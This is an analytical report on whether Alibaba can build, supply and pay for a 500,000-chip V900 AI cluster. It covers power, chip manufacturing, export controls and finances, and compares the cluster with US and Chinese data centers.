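A cluster of this size would use a lot of electricity even by Ulanqab's standards. The city's data centers used 4 billion kilowatt-hours in six months, an average of 0.92 GW, so one V900 cluster running at full load would use between two-thirds and 1.3 times as much as all of them combined. Ulanqab remains a possible site, because data-center consumption there grew by 85% in a year and other companies are planning sites on the same scale. Epoch projects 700 MW of IT power for the VNET campus by the third quarter of 2027. Yicai reported that the energy company Envision opened a computing hub in the city in August with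 a planned capacity of 2 GW.

For backup power, an older 12 MW Alibaba building in Ulanqab has 14 diesel generators, one of them a spare, and batteries that can carry the load for 15 minutes. At that ratio, a 0.6 to 1.2 GW cluster would need 700 to 1,400 generators of the same size. Alibaba could install fewer if it used the cluster mostly for training, because a training run can resume from a checkpoint after a power cut, while chatbot users would lose the service.

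### Alibaba's capacity and the 20 GW target

Goldman Sachs estimates that Alibaba Cloud has about 5 to 6 GW of capacity today, according to Ye. 钛媒体's *吴泳铭首先要给20GW“找工作* gives a wider range of 4 to 6 GW, which it attributes to Goldman and other institutions. Alibaba has not confirmed these figures.

The V900 cluster would take up 3–6% of the more than 20 GW of data center capacity that Alibaba wants by 2032. That target covers all the data centers Alibaba Cloud operates worldwide, including those for ordinary cloud services such as storage and databases, and those it builds with partners. Alibaba could reach it with hundreds of medium-sized sites, so the target is not evidence that the company plans a cluster of 500,000 chips.

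Goldman expects Alibaba Cloud to add 1 to 2 GW of capacity a year over the next several years, using its own, shared and leased sites. At that pace, the cluster would use up between four and 14 months' worth of new capacity. Even six years at 2 GW a year would bring the total to only 17 or 18 GW, so Alibaba would have to build faster towards the end to reach its target.

钛媒体's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调* reports that Eddie Wu told investors on 19 November that policies on computing had changed greatly in several parts of the world, and that Alibaba might lower its target of building more than 20 GW of data centres worldwide. 凤凰网 attributes the possible cut to new controls on chip exports, which the United States had announced three days earlier. Alibaba has not named a new target.

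A lower total could still leave room for the V900. Wu said in the same call that Alibaba would invest more actively in Chinese chips and their supply chain, and that its investment would peak in 2027 and the first half of 2028 as T-Head's output rose. Alibaba expects to rely mainly on T-Head for new AI computing power after 2027, according to 财新网's *阿里受芯片管制下调短期云业务增速预期 即时零售明显减亏* (2026). So the cuts may mostly affect data centers that would have used foreign chips.

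### One campus or several cities?

A cluster of this size would need several buildings. Its 0.6 to 1.2 GW would equal the capacity of 50 to 100 of the older 12 MW buildings. CUBE 5.0 buildings have five to ten times the computing power per square meter of the previous generation. If their electricity use per square meter rose as much, 5 to 20 buildings of the same floor area would be enough. Part of the gain presumably comes from more efficient chips, so the real number of buildings is probably higher. The VNET campus already has at least nine buildings, judging by Epoch AI's satellite images.

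Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel one kilometer of fiber, so it covers only about 1.2 kilometers in the 6 microseconds of delay that Wu Jiesheng gave for the new network. The table shows how long light needs over several distances, using approximate straight lines between the cities. Real cables take longer routes.

| Connection | Distance | Light's travel time, one way | Compared with 6 microseconds |
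|---|---|---|---|
| Neighboring buildings | 0.3 km | 1.5 microseconds | a quarter |
| Opposite ends of a large campus | 2 km | 10 microseconds | 1.7 times |
| Ulanqab to Zhangbei | 130 km | 0.65 milliseconds | 110 times |
| Ulanqab to Beijing | 350 km | 1.75 milliseconds | 290 times |
| Ulanqab to Zhongwei | 800 km | 4 milliseconds | 670 times |

The chips would fit on a compact campus. With 64 chips per rack and four square meters per rack, including aisles, the server halls would cover about 31,000 square meters, a little over four soccer fields. Power and cooling equipment might need several times as much space, but the buildings could still stand within a kilometer of each other.

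This makes Wu Jiesheng's remark about moving towards a "wide-area supernode" (广域超节点) puzzling. In networking, "wide-area" normally means between cities, but a message from Ulanqab to Zhongwei would take at least 27,000 times the 150 nanoseconds allowed inside an M890 supernode.

Alibaba has not defined the term. It may just mean a supernode that extends over many racks or a whole building, since Alibaba calls the AL64 a "distributed" optical supernode in its full name. It could also mean software that manages distant clusters as one pool and sends each job to wherever chips are free. That would fit Eddie Wu's keynote promise of a "super network" covering the whole world.

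Distant sites could still share a training run if each had complete copies of the model. Suppose Alibaba trained a model with 10 trillion parameters on 250,000 chips in Ulanqab and 250,000 in Zhongwei. Each site would average its own gradients and send the other the result, which is 20 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter. The arithmetic for one step might take 0.64 seconds, and sending the gradients within that time would require about 250 terabits per second in each direction. That is a lot for a long-distance line, but about ten pairs of modern fibers could carry it, and it is only about a thousandth of the bandwidth Alibaba states for the new network. The 4 milliseconds of travel time would add less than 1% to each step.

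## Can Alibaba obtain and pay for 500,000 V900s?

Alibaba could probably afford 500,000 V900s, but it is unlikely to have that many before 2028. T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, had shipped about 560,000 Zhenwu chips of all generations by April 2026, so one full cluster would need almost as many chips as it had ever delivered. Chinese chip manufacturers expect to be short of capacity throughout 2027, and Alibaba has not said which one will make the V900. Based on an average for AI data centers, the equipment might cost very roughly RMB 60–120 billion, while banks expect Alibaba to invest more than RMB 200 billion a year.

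### The size of the order

The chip count understates the size of the order. Based on T-Head's performance claims, one V900 performs as well as nine 810Es. A full cluster would therefore match 4.5 million 810Es, eight times as many chips as T-Head had shipped by April. It would also need about twice as much memory as all those earlier chips combined, if most of them were 810Es.

T-Head's roadmap dates the 810E to the second quarter of 2024. If shipments began then, T-Head delivered about 280,000 chips a year on average, and at that rate 500,000 would take 21 months. Output has probably risen since. Wu expects significant growth in annual shipments, according to a Reuters report that ChinaTechNews.com relayed in September. No newer total seems to be public. Bloomberg was still using 560,000 in September, four months after Alibaba announced it.

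Alibaba has not said how many of the chips go to outside customers. It counted more than 400 external customers in May and more than 650 customers in September. Its May statement gives the 560,000 chips and the number of customers as separate figures, though some coverage reads as if all the chips had gone to those customers. Companies that rent chips through Alibaba Cloud may also count as customers, and those chips stay in Alibaba's data centers.

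For scale, the research firm IDC counted 991,000 GPU accelerators shipped in all of China in the first half of 2026, over a quarter fewer than a year earlier, according to 中金在线's *AI芯片行业* (2026). The article puts the Chinese-made share at over 60%. An expert hosted by Deutsche Bank gave a far higher number, according to Zafar's *China's Domestic Chip Shipments To Surge To 5 Million Unites This Year* (2026).

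| Yardstick | Chips | A full cluster as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Zhenwu chips shipped by April 2026 | 560,000 | 89% |
| All GPU accelerators shipped in China, first half of 2026 | 991,000 | 50% |
| Chinese-made part of these, at 60% | 595,000 | 84% |
| Expert's forecast for Chinese chips in all of 2026 | 5 million | 10% |

Doubling IDC's half-year figure gives about 1.2 million Chinese chips a year, a quarter of the expert's forecast. The expert may include small inference chips, and IDC may leave out some processors it doesn't class as GPUs. IDC's figure is safer to use because it is based on past shipments.

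T-Head's share of the market is also uncertain. Morgan Stanley estimated in May that T-Head had about 5% of the market among Chinese suppliers, compared with 62% for Huawei, according to 虎嗅网's *阿里腾讯百度华为等将国产AI芯片写入主力排期* (2026). Five percent of 1.2 million is 60,000 chips a year, far below T-Head's own average of 280,000. Morgan Stanley may have measured revenue or left out chips that Alibaba keeps for itself.

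### Who would get the V900s?

T-Head is to supply most of Alibaba's new AI chips from 2027. Wu told investors on 19 November that T-Head's flagship chips will go first to training Alibaba's own models and then to close partners, as Chen (陈, 2026) reported in *阿里巴巴CEO吴泳铭：公司绝大部分新增AI芯片供给将以自研平头哥国产芯片为主*. Alibaba will buy chips from other Chinese makers for some of its inference.

This policy makes a large V900 cluster more likely, because it reserves the best chips for the work that benefits most from a single network. Relying mainly on T-Head would be a big change, since the unit supplies only about 10% of Alibaba Cloud's computing power today, according to a Goldman Sachs estimate in 钛媒体's September commentary. The medium-term target is 50%.

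One full cluster could close most of that gap. The 560,000 810Es, at 0.123 PFLOP/s each, have the peak speed of about 70,000 H100s. If that is a tenth of Alibaba Cloud's total, Alibaba Cloud has about 700,000 H100-equivalents. Adding 500,000 V900s at 1 PFLOP/s each would raise T-Head's share to nearly half. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because it ignores the M890s already installed and any chips that went elsewhere.

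### From wafer to finished chip

A V900 starts on a wafer, a disk of silicon 300 millimeters across. A foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies, builds the circuits in dozens of layers, then tests the chips and cuts them apart. Tiny defects ruin some of them, and large chips are more likely to be ruined because each has more area where a defect can occur.

T-Head has not published the V900's size or its yield (the share of chips that work), so the number of wafers needed can only be estimated roughly. A wafer has room for about 65 chips of 800 square millimeters, close to the largest size that standard machines can print. If each V900 uses one such chip and 60% of the chips work, 500,000 V900s need about 13,000 wafers. If each uses two and only 40% work, they need about 38,000. Spread over a year, that is about 1,100 to 3,200 wafers a month. A large modern factory processes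 tens of thousands a month, but few production lines in China can make circuits as fine as the V900's.

Nobody outside Alibaba seems to know who would manufacture the V900. US export controls largely keep Chinese firms from using TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. The obvious alternative is SMIC, China's largest foundry, but Bloomberg reported in September that it was unclear whether Alibaba works with it. Zafar says SMIC and Hua Hong, another Shanghai foundry, make most Chinese chips. One of them probably makes the V900, and SMIC has much more experience with advanced circuits.

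If SMIC makes the V900, T-Head has to share SMIC's production lines with larger customers. According to 钛媒体's July column *华为43%，寒武11%*, Huawei takes 43% of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026 and the chip designer Cambricon takes 11%, with 15 Chinese AI chip companies competing for the same lines. If Huawei and Cambricon are among the 15, the other 13 share the remaining 46%, an average of 3.5% each.

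SMIC also gets fewer working chips from its equipment than TSMC does. Export controls keep the newest lithography machines, which print the circuits, out of China. With older machines, SMIC has to expose the finest layers several times, which takes more machine time and creates more chances for defects.

#### Memory

Memory may be harder to get than wafers. The memory capacities of the three Zhenwu chips are consistent with six stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) per chip, with stack size growing from 16 to 24 to 36 GB. If so, 500,000 V900s would need 3 million 36 GB stacks.

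Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron, dominate HBM production. The United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024. T-Head has not named its supplier and could be using stockpiled memory, a Chinese source or both.

Chinese companies are developing their own HBM. 虎嗅网 reported that Huawei will present a custom HBM design at a chip conference in 2027, and that CXMT, China's main maker of ordinary memory chips, already has about 10% of worldwide memory revenue. The publication cautions that a conference paper is a long way from mass production. It expects companies to make up for scarce memory with supernodes and fast links until Chinese HBM is plentiful. That would help Alibaba use its chips better, but each V900 would still need 216 GB of memory.

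#### Packaging and optics

The next step, advanced packaging, mounts the processor and its memory stacks side by side on a base with very fine wiring. It is a separate bottleneck because a mistake can waste a working processor and six expensive memory stacks. 虎嗅网 lists packaging yield and wafer capacity as the limits on how many AI chips China can ship.

The optical modules are less likely than wafers or memory to hold up production. Several companies can make them, and Alibaba Cloud could use copper links until it has enough modules, but it has no such fallback for the other two.

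### How tight will 2027 be?

Zhao Haijun, co-chief executive of SMIC, said on 13 November that the industry expects foundry capacity to be very tight in 2027 and to remain tight until the middle or second half of 2028. Zhang (张, 2026) reported his remarks in *中芯国际赵海军：AI算力供不应求，2027年半导体代工产能将非常紧缺*. Zhao expects AI-related memory supply to roughly match demand after mid-2028, though processors may remain scarce. Foundries benefit when customers fear a shortage, but Wu, who is on the buying side, also expects 2027 and 2028 to be the tightest years.

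Other chip designers are already paying to secure supply. Cambricon's inventory passed RMB 10 billion by the end of September, and operating cash flow at Hygon, another Chinese designer, fell by 208%, turning into an outflow. 虎嗅网 attributes both changes to large advance orders with foundries, packaging companies and memory suppliers. Alibaba has much more cash than either company, which should help it when suppliers want money up front. Huawei already holds the largest share of the production lines, an advantage that is harder to match with cash.

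The V900 may also have little time for testing. Wu said on 20 August that T-Head's second-generation chip would tape out and enter production in the second half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Alibaba expects second-generation T-Head chip to tape out and enter production* (2026). Tape-out is when a designer sends the finished design to the factory. The M890 was already serving customers by then, so Wu may have meant the V900. If so, T-Head has at most about nine months between tape-out and mass production in early 2027. A serious fault in the first samples would probably delay mass production, because a corrected design has to go through the factory again.

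Alibaba's schedule leaves no room for such a delay. Wu said in the November call that V900 supernode clusters would enter commercial use at scale in the second quarter of 2027, according to the transcript in 中财网's *阿里巴巴电话会* (2026). He gave no cluster size, so a few tens of thousands of chips would be enough to keep that promise.

### What do the new US controls change?

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department extended its controls to data centers outside China. According to 凤凰网, citing TechCrunch, any data center that might supply computing power to companies in China or other restricted countries must now apply for a license when it buys advanced AI chips or servers. Data centers that already serve such companies have 90 days, until about mid-February 2027, to get one. *Alibaba Cloud* (Sean, 2026), a newsletter analysis of the quarterly results, describes the rule more narrowly, as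 covering some overseas deals that provide large amounts of computing power.

The rule doesn't restrict Chinese chips in Chinese data centers, so it doesn't stop Alibaba from building a V900 cluster. It makes the V900 more important, because Alibaba can no longer count on renting Nvidia chips abroad while it waits for its own. Wu expects cloud revenue to grow by 30–45% next year, down from 53% in the latest quarter, and by more than 50% again in 2028 as Chinese chips become plentiful. Sean concludes that the bottleneck is Alibaba's own chips "at volume", not demand.

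But the rule also sends Alibaba's competitors to the same factories. Analysts at the bank Maybank wrote in late November that strict enforcement would shift demand from overseas data centers to China's chip industry, according to 虎嗅网. They expect the gap to widen between Chinese AI companies that have their own chips and those that don't. Tencent has said the limits on overseas computing will make its next Hunyuan model take longer to train. It expects all Chinese companies to depend on domestic suppliers in the long run. Tencent invested RMB 81.4 billion in the third quarter, considerably more than Alibaba.

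Imports are unlikely to relieve the pressure soon. 虎嗅网 reported that AMD had permission to export 300,000 AI chips to China but had not shipped them by late November.

### Can Alibaba pay for it?

In February 2025 Alibaba promised to invest at least RMB 380 billion (about $53 billion) in AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. It had spent about RMB 190 billion by the end of June 2026. Capital spending in the following quarter was RMB 50.5 billion, mostly for cloud infrastructure, which brings the total to around RMB 240 billion. At that pace, the remaining RMB 140 billion would last until about the middle of 2027, only months after V900 production begins, so Alibaba would have to pay for most of a V900 cluster with money beyond the RMB 380 billion minimum.

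The spending has already strained the company's finances. The table combines figures from 阿里巴巴集團's June-quarter results announcement, *2026年六月底止季度業績公告* (2026), with figures from 钛媒体 and 凤凰网.

| RMB billion | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | 67.7 | 50.5 |
| Free cash flow | −44.7 | −34.5 |
| Operating profit | 15.2 | 29.1 |
| Net profit | 10.4 | 64.4 |
| Adjusted profit of AI cloud and computing | 5.6 | 8.8 |
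| Adjusted profit of AI labs and apps | −13.9 | −10.5 |
| Cash and liquid investments at the end | 474.5 | 487.9 |

Alibaba's net profit fell 75% from a year earlier in the June quarter, and its operating profit fell 57%. Heavy spending on technology was an important cause, but Alibaba also wrote down the value of past acquisitions and earned less from its investments. In the September quarter, net profit more than tripled. The increase is weak evidence of how the AI business performed, because interest and investment gains of RMB 73.3 billion exceeded the entire net profit.

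Free cash flow, the money left after running the business and paying for equipment, is a better guide. It was negative in both quarters, although customers' advance payments for cloud services reduced the second outflow, according to 东方财富网's *阿里最新财报* (2026). Wu doesn't expect it to turn positive until the second half of 2028.

Alibaba sold new shares for HK$80 billion (about $10.2 billion) in August to help pay for its AI plans, its first such sale since its Hong Kong listing in 2019. It sold them at 8.4% below the market price, and its stock fell 8.5% on the day of the news. The proceeds, around RMB 68 billion, were larger than the increase in Alibaba's cash between June and the end of September.

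T-Head may soon raise money of its own. In May, Quartz, citing Bloomberg, reported a plan to list the unit, and Alibaba's chief financial officer confirmed in November that T-Head had filed confidentially. It is expected to raise at least $2–3 billion in Hong Kong in 2027, according to market reports cited by 虎嗅网. That would pay for only a small part of a large cluster. The prospectus may also be useful to outsiders, since such documents usually describe a company's sales and its dependence on major customers and suppliers.

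#### What would the cluster cost?

T-Head has not published a price for the V900 or for a supernode. The only sourced basis for an estimate is a figure from the bank UBS, reported by 钛媒体, of about RMB 100 billion of computing equipment for each new gigawatt of AI data centers. At that rate, the cluster's 0.6 to 1.2 GW would require RMB 60–120 billion of equipment, not including the cost of buildings and power supply.

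The real cost could be quite different. Alibaba pays only to design and make its own chips, while Nvidia's prices include a large profit. Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* reports that Wu expects much better cloud margins by 2028 for this reason. Low yields and scarce memory would push the cost up. Alibaba already partly attributes its higher capital spending to rising chip component prices, according to 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026).

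Even the upper estimate is about a quarter of Alibaba's cash and liquid investments, and it fits within what banks expect the company to invest. Ye (叶) cites forecasts from Citi and Goldman Sachs, both made after the September keynote.

| RMB billion | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citi | 258 | 283 | 282 | 823 |
| Goldman Sachs (fiscal years) | 209 | 243 | 260 | 712 |

Alibaba spent RMB 118 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027, which ends in March 2027. At that rate, it would spend about RMB 236 billion over the full year, which is between Citi's and Goldman's forecasts. Citi assumes that partners will share the cost of new data centers. Goldman considers the spending manageable and expects Alibaba to fund it from its online shops, growing cloud profits, cash and new financing. Both banks made their forecasts before the November rule, which may reduce spending on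 foreign chips or bring forward spending on Chinese ones.

Reports differ on when Wu expects the spending to peak. Yicai Global reported that he said Alibaba is already moving past the heaviest period, while 凤凰网 reported a peak in 2027 and early 2028. The later peak fits better with his forecast for free cash flow and with the start of V900 production.

### Will the chips arrive, and will customers use them?

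Wu expects worldwide demand for computing to exceed supply for several years. According to 硬码科技派's *吴泳铭：平头哥三代GPU加速推进，正成为阿里全栈AI的支撑底座* (2026), he said the supply chains for the V900 in 2027 and the J900 in 2028 were moving into large-scale production. He also said Chinese computing power was developing faster than Alibaba had expected. Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026) quotes him as saying that more capacity in 2027 and 2028 would make the pace of the company's model development "more controllable".

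T-Head's upcoming listing gives Wu an incentive to sound confident about its chips. But in the same call he lowered his forecast for cloud growth, which he would be unlikely to do if he expected plenty of V900s early in the year. Customers' advance payments also support his claim about demand, since companies rarely pay early for something they can easily get elsewhere.

Analysts at Counterpoint Research place more weight on manufacturing. Neil Shah told the Associated Press that China can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, which helps it stay strong in its home market. His colleague Parv Sharma said that closing the gap also depends on progress at China's foundries, not just on chip design. The main weakness of the V900 plan is therefore that using more chips takes more wafers, which China lacks. SMIC's own outlook for 2027 supports Sharma's point.

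钛媒体's commentary questions whether customers will keep so much equipment busy. Chips lose value every day, even when idle. Wu told investors in August that Alibaba could earn back its spending on computing within three years, but the commentary points out that this requires profit margins to stay at today's level and the chips to be fully used. It also compares AI revenue, which was running at RMB 49.5 billion a year in the June quarter, with capital spending at an annual rate of RMB 271 billion, which makes revenue 18% of spending.

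That ratio has improved quickly. AI products brought in RMB 17.9 billion in the September quarter (about RMB 72 billion annualized), equal to 35% of capital spending that quarter. Part of the improvement came from lower spending, so one quarter is weak evidence of a trend. The combined loss of Alibaba's two AI divisions also shrank, from RMB 8.2 billion to RMB 1.7 billion.

The doubts about demand matter more for the years after 2028 than for the first V900s. The commentary is mainly about the 20 GW target for 2032, which it says depends on demand that does not exist yet. In 2027 Alibaba is more likely to be short of chips than of customers. A cluster that takes until 2029 to fill would face more of the risk that 钛媒体 describes, because by then SMIC expects the shortage to ease and T-Head plans to be selling the J900.

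How long it takes to collect 500,000 V900s depends on T-Head's output and on how much of it Alibaba puts in one place.

| V900s per year | All go to one cluster | Half go to one cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 280,000 (T-Head's past average) | 21 months | 43 months |
| 560,000 | 11 months | 21 months |
| 1 million | 6 months | 12 months |

The middle row seems a reasonable guess for the first two years. Goldman expects Alibaba Cloud to add 1 to 2 GW each year, enough for about 400,000 to 1.7 million V900s. If most of Alibaba's new chips come from T-Head, Alibaba will need hundreds of thousands of V900s a year even without building a very large cluster. Doubling T-Head's past output would still be difficult in a year when wafers are scarce, because each V900 certainly needs more memory than an 810E and probably more silicon.

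If production starts in the first quarter of 2027 and half the chips go to one site, the middle row implies a full cluster around the end of 2028. Alibaba could complete the cluster in early 2028 if it sent every V900 there, but its close partners and its own V900 inference service would get none.

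## How does it compare with US training clusters?

If each V900 is about as fast as an Nvidia H100, a cluster of 500,000 would have about a third of the computing speed of Colossus 2, the largest AI data center now operating in the United States. It would be about four times as fast as the largest Chinese campus discussed below. But Alibaba is unlikely to have that many V900s before 2028, and by the middle of that year a Microsoft site in Wisconsin may be nine times as fast as the cluster.

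### Why chip counts mislead

More than a year ago, in October 2025, the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 of the company's Trainium2 chips were running at one site in Indiana, where they serve the AI company Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) estimates that the site then had the computing power of only 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 0.6 H100s per Trainium2 chip.

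Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Memphis, had fewer chips in June 2026 than the 500,000 planned as the maximum for Alibaba's cluster, but nearly four times the computing speed. SpaceX's stock-market filing lists two groups of 110,000 Nvidia chips each and at least 220,000 more, about 440,000 in total. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) rates them at 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 2.5 per chip.

Alibaba's site in Zhangbei is a more extreme case. Epoch AI estimates that it has 32,000 H100-equivalents and uses Nvidia's H20, which has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. The site therefore probably has about 210,000 AI chips already, but its computing speed is about 2% of Colossus 2's. The H20 is better at inference than its arithmetic speed suggests, because its memory is fast.

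Announced sizes can also be far larger than what is running. Envision's new campus in Ulanqab will support one million AI chips "when fully built", according to w.media's *Envision commissions 2 GW AI infrastructure campus in Inner Mongolia* (2026). The planned computing speed is one million PFLOP/s, or 1 PFLOP/s per chip. By November the campus had 48,000 H100-equivalents in operation, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026). That is about 5% of the planned speed, if the plan uses a 16-bit figure.

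A company's total fleet is also different from a single cluster. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* that Anthropic was using a million Trainium2 chips by late October 2025. These were spread over three states, with only about half in Indiana.

Even a single site may not be one cluster. Epoch AI generally treats buildings less than 10 km apart as one data center, whether or not a network joins them. SpaceX, Anthropic and the coding-software company Cursor share Colossus 2. Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio consists of tents, leased halls and ordinary buildings along the length of a business park. Alibaba's figure of 500,000 is the number of chips on one network, so comparing it with whole US sites may make US clusters look somewhat larger than they are.

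### The largest US sites

The top-ranked data center by power capacity has changed twice since September, when Epoch AI's ranking put Colossus 2 first with an estimated 946 MW. New Carlisle had passed it by 6 November with 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 was first again at the end of November, with 1,246 MW.

Epoch's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so small differences between sites may reflect estimation error.

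Epoch also defines an H100-equivalent by eight-bit speed, while the V900 scenarios use 16-bit speed. Both definitions give the same result for chips that are twice as fast in eight-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, as the H100 and Nvidia's recent chips are. The V900's ratio of eight-bit to 16-bit speed is unknown. The low scenario assumes that the V900's gains are mostly in formats shorter than 16 bits, so that cluster might count as more than 250,000 H100-equivalents under Epoch's definition.

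The table ranks the sites by current computing speed and places the V900 cluster among them. The chip counts for sites with Nvidia's current chips assume 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip. The V900's power range is based on the earlier estimate of 1 to 2 kilowatts per chip, excluding cooling.

| Site or cluster | Chips | H100-equivalents | IT power | Projected for end of 2027 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
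| Colossus 2 (SpaceX, Anthropic, Cursor) | about 580,000 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | 1,824,000; 1,531 MW | Operating, expanding |
| Stargate Abilene (OpenAI) | about 400,000 | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | No change | Operating |
| **V900 cluster, high scenario** | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 500–1,000 MW | No date | Announced as a design limit |
| New Carlisle (Anthropic, Amazon) | over 1 million | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | No change | Operating, expanding |
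| Prometheus (Meta) | about 300,000 | 770,000 | 676 MW | 989,000; 868 MW | Operating, expanding |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | about 300,000 | 769,000 | 636 MW | No change | Operating |
| Pryor North (Google) | not estimated | 637,000 | 368 MW | No change | Operating |
| **V900 cluster, middle scenario** | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500–1,000 MW | No date | Announced as a design limit |
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | about 180,000 | 446,000 | 369 MW | 889,000; 737 MW | Operating, expanding |
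| **V900 cluster, low scenario** | 500,000 | 250,000 | 500–1,000 MW | No date | Announced as a design limit |
| Hyperion (Meta) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Under construction |

Some of the "operating" figures include buildings that nobody outside the companies has confirmed are open. Oracle, which owns the chips in Abilene, said on 10 September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) assumes the last two opened around 1 November, because earlier buildings took about seven months to open from a similar stage. Without those two, Abilene would have 764,000 H100-equivalents.

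Prometheus's projected capacity is similarly uncertain. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026) has the site growing from 536,000 to 770,000 H100-equivalents on 30 November, when Epoch expected two gas power plants to be running at full capacity. Drone footage from September showed one plant's turbines in place but not yet running.

Google's site does the most computing per watt. Epoch AI's *Google Pryor (North)* (2026) implies that the site uses 0.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026) implies 0.8 for Microsoft's site. New Carlisle uses about 1.3, which is why it ranks second in power but only third in computing speed.

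The V900 cluster would rank much higher by power than by computing speed. At 1,000 MW, it would be third today, just behind New Carlisle, but in the low scenario it would have less than a third of New Carlisle's computing speed.

### When would the V900 cluster match a US site?

In the high scenario, the cluster would match OpenAI's current Abilene site. That would require each V900 to have a dense 16-bit speed of about 2 PFLOP/s, twice the best estimate, and Alibaba to install all 500,000 chips.

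In the middle scenario, the V900 cluster would have slightly more computing power than the first building at Fairwater Wisconsin, which has been running since April, but less than every other operating site in the table. Amazon's New Carlisle site passed 500,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026, according to Epoch's timeline. If Alibaba completed the cluster at the end of 2028, it would reach that level nearly three years after Amazon did.

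The low scenario resembles Abilene at the end of 2025, when it had two finished buildings and 255,000 H100-equivalents. All the operating US sites in the table are now larger than that.

Three US sites are due to grow by the time the first V900s reach customers in 2027. Microsoft should open its second Wisconsin building around February, which would double the site to 889,000 H100-equivalents. Meta plans to add three leased buildings to Prometheus between January and July, and SpaceX is adding a third building to Colossus 2. In the middle scenario, even a complete V900 cluster would then rank below all seven operating US sites in the table.

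Several much larger US expansions are due in 2028, the first year in which Alibaba could plausibly fill the cluster.

| Site | Projected date | H100-equivalents | V900 cluster, middle scenario, as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | March 2028 | 1.7 million | 29% |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | May 2028 | 4.5 million | 11% |
| Stargate, Shackelford County, Texas | Late 2028 | 4.2 million | 12% |
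| Hyperion, first stage | End of 2028 | 2.8 million | 18% |
| Hyperion, full size | End of 2029 | 5.2 million | 10% |

Much of this growth comes from newer chips. In Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026), buildings 3 to 11 add about 1,500 MW and 3.6 million H100-equivalents, or about 0.4 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. In the middle scenario, the V900 would need 1 to 2 kilowatts for the same speed.

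These dates are far from certain. Crews were still leveling the ground for the nine new buildings in Wisconsin in May 2026, and Epoch AI assumed that the buildings would take two years. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* (2026) ties Hyperion's dates to the completion of gas power plants. Epoch also raised its projection of Hyperion's full size from 1,632 to 2,064 MW during November.

Even if every US expansion due in 2028 slipped past the end of that year, Colossus 2 would still have 1.8 million H100-equivalents, provided its third building is not badly late. The V900 cluster would have 27% of that in the middle scenario and 55% in the high one.

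The gap would be even larger if the past trend continued. Epoch AI calculated that the record for computing speed at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, counting from the end of November 2026, the record would reach about 17 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028. No project in the table comes close to that, and power supply seems likely to slow the trend. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a slower doubling time of ten months for the record in power.

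### How large are China's other clusters?

A full V900 cluster would be very large by Chinese standards. Epoch AI expects the VNET campus in Ulanqab, the largest of the other Chinese sites, to grow from 123,000 to 388,000 H100-equivalents by around September 2027. Epoch guesses that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses the campus. A V900 cluster would exceed the enlarged campus in the middle scenario but not in the low one.

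| Site or cluster | Chips | H100-equivalents | IT power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNET, Ulanqab | about 160,000 | 123,000 | 221 MW | Operating, expanding |
| Huawei Horinger | 112,000 | 81,000 | 170 MW | Operating, expanding |
| DeepSeek, Inner Mongolia | 160,000 or more | about 70,000 | not reported for these chips | Reported plan |
| Huawei Wuhu | 173,000 | 53,000 | 197 MW | Operating, expanding |
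| Envision Galaxy, Ulanqab | not estimated | 48,000 | 118 MW | Operating, expanding |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | about 210,000 | 32,000 | 169 MW | Operating |
| Alibaba's M890 cluster | up to 100,000 | about 30,000 | not published | Network operating, number installed unknown |
| Sugon Dawning 8000 | 100,000 | unknown | unknown | Exhibited in July 2026 |

The M890 row assumes a dense speed of 0.3 PFLOP/s per chip. On that assumption, a full V900 cluster would be about 17 times as fast as a full M890 cluster, because it would have five times as many chips, each roughly three times as fast.

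Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, is Huawei's flagship AI site. Cottier and Bye (2026) report in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that it had about 7% of the computing speed of Colossus 2 in November. That share has since fallen to about 5% because Colossus 2 has grown. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents by February 2028, when a building that can reportedly hold 100,000 of Huawei's newer chips should open.

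About 84,000 of the chips Epoch counts at Huawei's Wuhu site, nearly half the total, are Nvidia H20s. If this is right, even China's largest AI chip designer does not fill its data centers entirely with its own chips.

Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips for a new site in Inner Mongolia (TechNode, September 2026). The timing depends on how fast Huawei can make the chips. They would fill only part of the site, which DeepSeek wants to expand to about a gigawatt.

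Gizmochina (2025) reports that Huawei's Gui'an site in southwestern China forms a 160,000-card cluster from 432 supernodes of 384 chips each, and has run for over two years without major incidents. Huawei launched the 384-chip supernode only in April 2025, so the two years must refer mainly to older equipment. The 160,000 figure may well be a design limit too.

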